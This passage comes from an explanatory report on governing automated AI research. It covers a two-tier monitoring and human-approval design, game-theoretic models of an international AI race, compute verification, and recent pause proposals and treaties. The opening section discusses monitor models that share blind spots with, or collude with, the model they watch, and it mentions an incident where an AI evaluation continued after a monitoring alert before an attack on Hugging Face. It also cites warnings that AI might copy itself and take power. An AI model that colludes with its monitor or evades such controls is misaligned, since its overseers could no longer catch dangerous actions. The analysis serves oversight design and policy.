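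One monitoring model, from the same company as the research model, checks every action. Because it may share the research model's blind spots or collude with it, a second monitor from a different company checks all non-routine actions and a sample of routine ones. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of the dangerous actions that both check will get past them. If the second monitor misses half of what the first one misses, 5% will. A laboratory may refuse to let a rival's model monitor its research, so Ginns and colleagues accept that the law might have to require it.

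Any monitor can freeze the work immediately, but only a person on an independent review panel can restart it. The panel reports to a government body and can bypass the company's board. These rules would have mattered at OpenAI, where staff saw a monitoring alert before the attack on Hugging Face and decided the evaluation could continue.

Ginns and colleagues tested the design on five imagined incidents, each based on something AI systems had done in real experiments. The design stopped three before they took effect. Such an exercise is useful for finding weaknesses, but the designers were judging their own system on paper. The people who approve changes would also face much more pressure in a real laboratory.

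If a laboratory's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 2% need approval, and each review takes ten minutes, the laboratory needs just over four full-time reviewers. If the agents become ten times faster, it needs about 42. It could hire them or slow the agents down, but the cheapest response would be to move more actions into the routine tier, where they don't need approval. The review panel would therefore need to control which actions go in each tier, as well as the freezes.

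State-assigned evaluators under AB 1 could do some of the panel's work, and SB 27's waiting period could give them time to examine each successor before the laboratory used it. The evaluators would still need tests that had not saturated. If the tests could no longer measure a successor's abilities, the person asked to approve it would need the right to refuse for that reason alone.

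## Whether limits can hold across borders

A strict national law might drive research abroad or help a less accountable rival, as Koonin warns. In American debates that rival is usually China. Fortune (2026) reports a "long held belief" that pausing AI development would give China an advantage.

A laboratory cannot easily move abroad, because it depends on huge data centres and on staff who may not want to leave. A country can also apply its rules to every model sold there, as the EU does, though this has little effect on research inside a foreign company. The worry about a rival is harder to answer than the worry about relocation.

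### A race between two countries

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to limit automated AI research or race ahead. If they make the same choice, each gains 6 points. If only one races, it gains 10 points from its lead and the other gains 2. Racing also risks a disaster that would make each country lose 40 points, wherever it began. The risk is 5% if one country races, an expected loss of 2 points for each country, and 10% if both do, an expected loss of 4 points each. In the table, country A's result comes first.

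| | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets 2 points more by racing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, although holding back together would have given them 6 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) makes the same comparison.

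In this game, critics are right that a country loses by limiting its research alone. But the race leaves both countries worse off than if both had limited their research, which is a reason to seek an agreement.

The outcome depends on the size of the risk. If each racing country added 10 percentage points of risk instead of 5, racing would be no better than holding back, whatever the other country did. At any higher risk, a country would do better to limit its research even if its rival didn't. Two governments may therefore disagree about whether to race because they disagree about how dangerous the research is.

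Whether a limit can hold also depends on its type. Suppose the two countries only require developers to retest models after they change, and that this removes the risk. A country that skipped the tests would save little time, so its lead might be worth 6.5 points instead of 10. Subtracting the expected loss of 2 leaves 4.5, less than the 6 it would get by testing. A country can therefore adopt light requirements without waiting for its rivals, while a ban or a tight computing cap is much harder to sustain alone.

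### How often inspectors would have to catch a cheat

Now suppose both countries agree to a limit, and each will start racing if it catches the other cheating. A country that cheats gets 8 points if it escapes detection and 2 if it is caught early, because a race then begins. If v is the chance of being caught, cheating yields 8 − 6v points on average. Keeping the agreement yields 6, so cheating is the worse choice when v is above one third. Inspectors could therefore miss many violations and still deter cheating.

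Detection would have to be more likely if it tended to come late. A country that had already built up a lead might keep 5 points after its rival found out, and the chance of detection would then have to exceed two thirds to deter it. If it could keep 6 or more, even certain detection would not be enough. Late detection is a particular danger with recursive self-improvement (RSI), because a head start of a few months could keep growing.

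False alarms also weaken an agreement. If an honest country has a 20% chance of facing a false accusation that restarts the race, keeping the agreement is worth only 5.2 points. Even with early detection, inspectors would then need to catch about 47% of cheats.

### What inspectors could measure

A very large training run is hard to hide completely. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. To reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's law within 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, these chips would draw around 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes. Inspectors could look for the power lines and cooling equipment, and compare the chips at each site with manufacturers' sales records.

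These signs will become less useful as methods improve. If developers needed half as much computing each year for the same result, after five years they could do that run with 1,000 chips, which would be much easier to hide.

Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save snapshots of the weights they are training, so that inspectors could compare a random sample with the developer's records. If 1% of a company's 100,000 chips took part in a forbidden run, checking 300 at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one that had, though they could sample only the chips they knew about.

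Research by AI agents on a company's existing computers is much harder to detect. A chip does much the same arithmetic whether it is running an agent that designs the next model or answering a customer's question, and satellite images don't show the difference. Inspectors would have to read the agents' work, which might include the company's most valuable secrets. SB 27's evaluators would face the same problem, but international inspectors might come from a rival country.

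METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged widely, which showed that even a cooperative company is hard to measure. Estimates that imprecise would make it hard to enforce a treaty that limited the pace of research. A treaty that required particular safeguards, such as human approval of each successor, would give inspectors something more definite to check.

Anthropic says that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever kept going during a pause could inherit the lead. It cites the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can verify an agreement about complex technology. Under that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each let the other's inspectors watch the gates of a former missile plant. But Anthropic also says that such arrangements took decades to build. The treaty ended in 2019, when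 the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

### Proposals from scientists and companies

None of the main international proposals since 2024 is legally binding. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself, or build new systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, but they signed as individuals and could not commit their governments. A treaty would need narrower wording, because this wording would also cover spam filters that improve by learning from new email.

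On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a sensible strategy in the game above because Anthropic would avoid being the only one to hold back. But nobody can make Anthropic follow through, and it would judge for itself whether its rivals had slowed down. The company accepts that a credible pause also needs agreed rules on what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

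*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in China, points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public days before it called for the pause, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The timing doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it helps explain why a rival might suspect a leading company of wanting everyone to stop while it was ahead, and why outside verification would matter more than assurances.

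*Pacing the Frontier*, a July open letter from employees of the leading companies, asks the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It had 1,224 signatures at first, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and more than 1,300 in August, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. Just under half of the early signatures came from Anthropic, and SpaceX's AI division was missing.

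The signatories did not promise to slow down or ask anyone else to do so yet. One of them, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, mentioned antitrust law as an obstacle. It often prohibits rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so even willing companies might need a government to authorise a joint slowdown.

### Proposals from governments and the UN

Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. The President of the Republic of Finland published their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, on 21 September. The countries included Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa, and their number had reached 21 a day later, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The first signatories did not include the United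 States or China.

The leaders also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models crossed capability thresholds. The power to bring states together could matter for RSI, but a meeting would not halt research. Testing before deployment would also not cover internal use if "deployment" meant only public release.

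In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. He called the leaders' proposals "excellent first steps" but wanted countries to press companies to limit RSI immediately, until researchers had made it safe. He also wanted governments to invest in hardware verification for a future deal that included China and the United States, and he opposed any liability shield for the companies. He noted that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed on-site safety inspectors the previous week. The countries in the first list would struggle to impose Brakel's immediate limit themselves, because most of the leading laboratories are elsewhere.

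Some of those laboratories joined an agreement with governments, the Paris Call of 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Japan's Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

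Developers who signed promised to install ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This promise is more relevant to self-improvement than a test before release. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable discretion. The Dutch text lists verification among the areas needing immediate results, but the Canadian one does not. Neither text sets a common limit, a deadline or a penalty. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked teeth.

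In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that isolated voluntary pauses that nobody could verify would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he gave countries a year to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

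The Secretary-General cannot impose such a framework, and a UN General Assembly resolution would not bind countries as a treaty does. A shared testing regime could still be useful before any treaty existed, because inspectors from different countries would at least measure the same thing.

### What China has said about loss of control

China's official documents treat loss of control over AI as a real danger. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control at all times. In 2024 a national standards committee published a safety framework warning that future AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to take power from people. The second version, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. The framework is guidance for developers and officials, so it gives no one the right to inspect a Chinese laboratory.

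The two governments have also agreed on one limit. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They set up no inspections, but neither country had much to gain from letting AI make that decision. A limit that slowed AI research would be much more tempting to break.

China and the United States disagree about who should make the rules and who should have the technology. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and its 2023 initiative opposed using technological monopolies to hold other countries back. Brookings (2026) describes a widening divide between the two at the AI summits of summer 2026. Verification could deepen that divide, because an accurate count of China's chips would help inspectors check compliance with a treaty but also help American officials find gaps in their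 export controls. China might therefore refuse the count even if it intended to keep the agreement.

### The long talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have already spent years discussing a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross asked them to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also asked them to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest.

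The word "sufficiently" means that a commander need not know which tank a missile will hit, but must know that it will attack tanks and not buses. A weapon that kept learning in the field could fail this test. Lawmakers could apply a similar standard to other self-changing systems by asking whether a developer can show what kinds of harm a system might cause.

China has proposed including self-change in the definition of the weapons a ban would cover. In a 2018 paper, it listed five features of these weapons, including "evolution", meaning that the weapon learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected. The others included having no human involvement at all and being impossible to stop once started. If a weapon needed all five features to count, a ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want to buy. A country can support a ban in public and still define it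 so narrowly that it doesn't affect the country's own plans.

The talks began in Geneva in 2014 under a convention on conventional weapons that works by consensus, so one country can block a treaty. In 2023 Guterres and the president of the Red Cross asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. This September, ministers at a forum in New York called for negotiations to begin at the convention's review conference in November. The forum's co-sponsors included the Red Cross, Brakel's institute and six governments. On 24 November, Guterres was still urging states to start negotiations, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

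Countries that want a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines did. More than 160 countries joined that ban, though the United States, Russia and China did not, and many members destroyed their stockpiles. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia.
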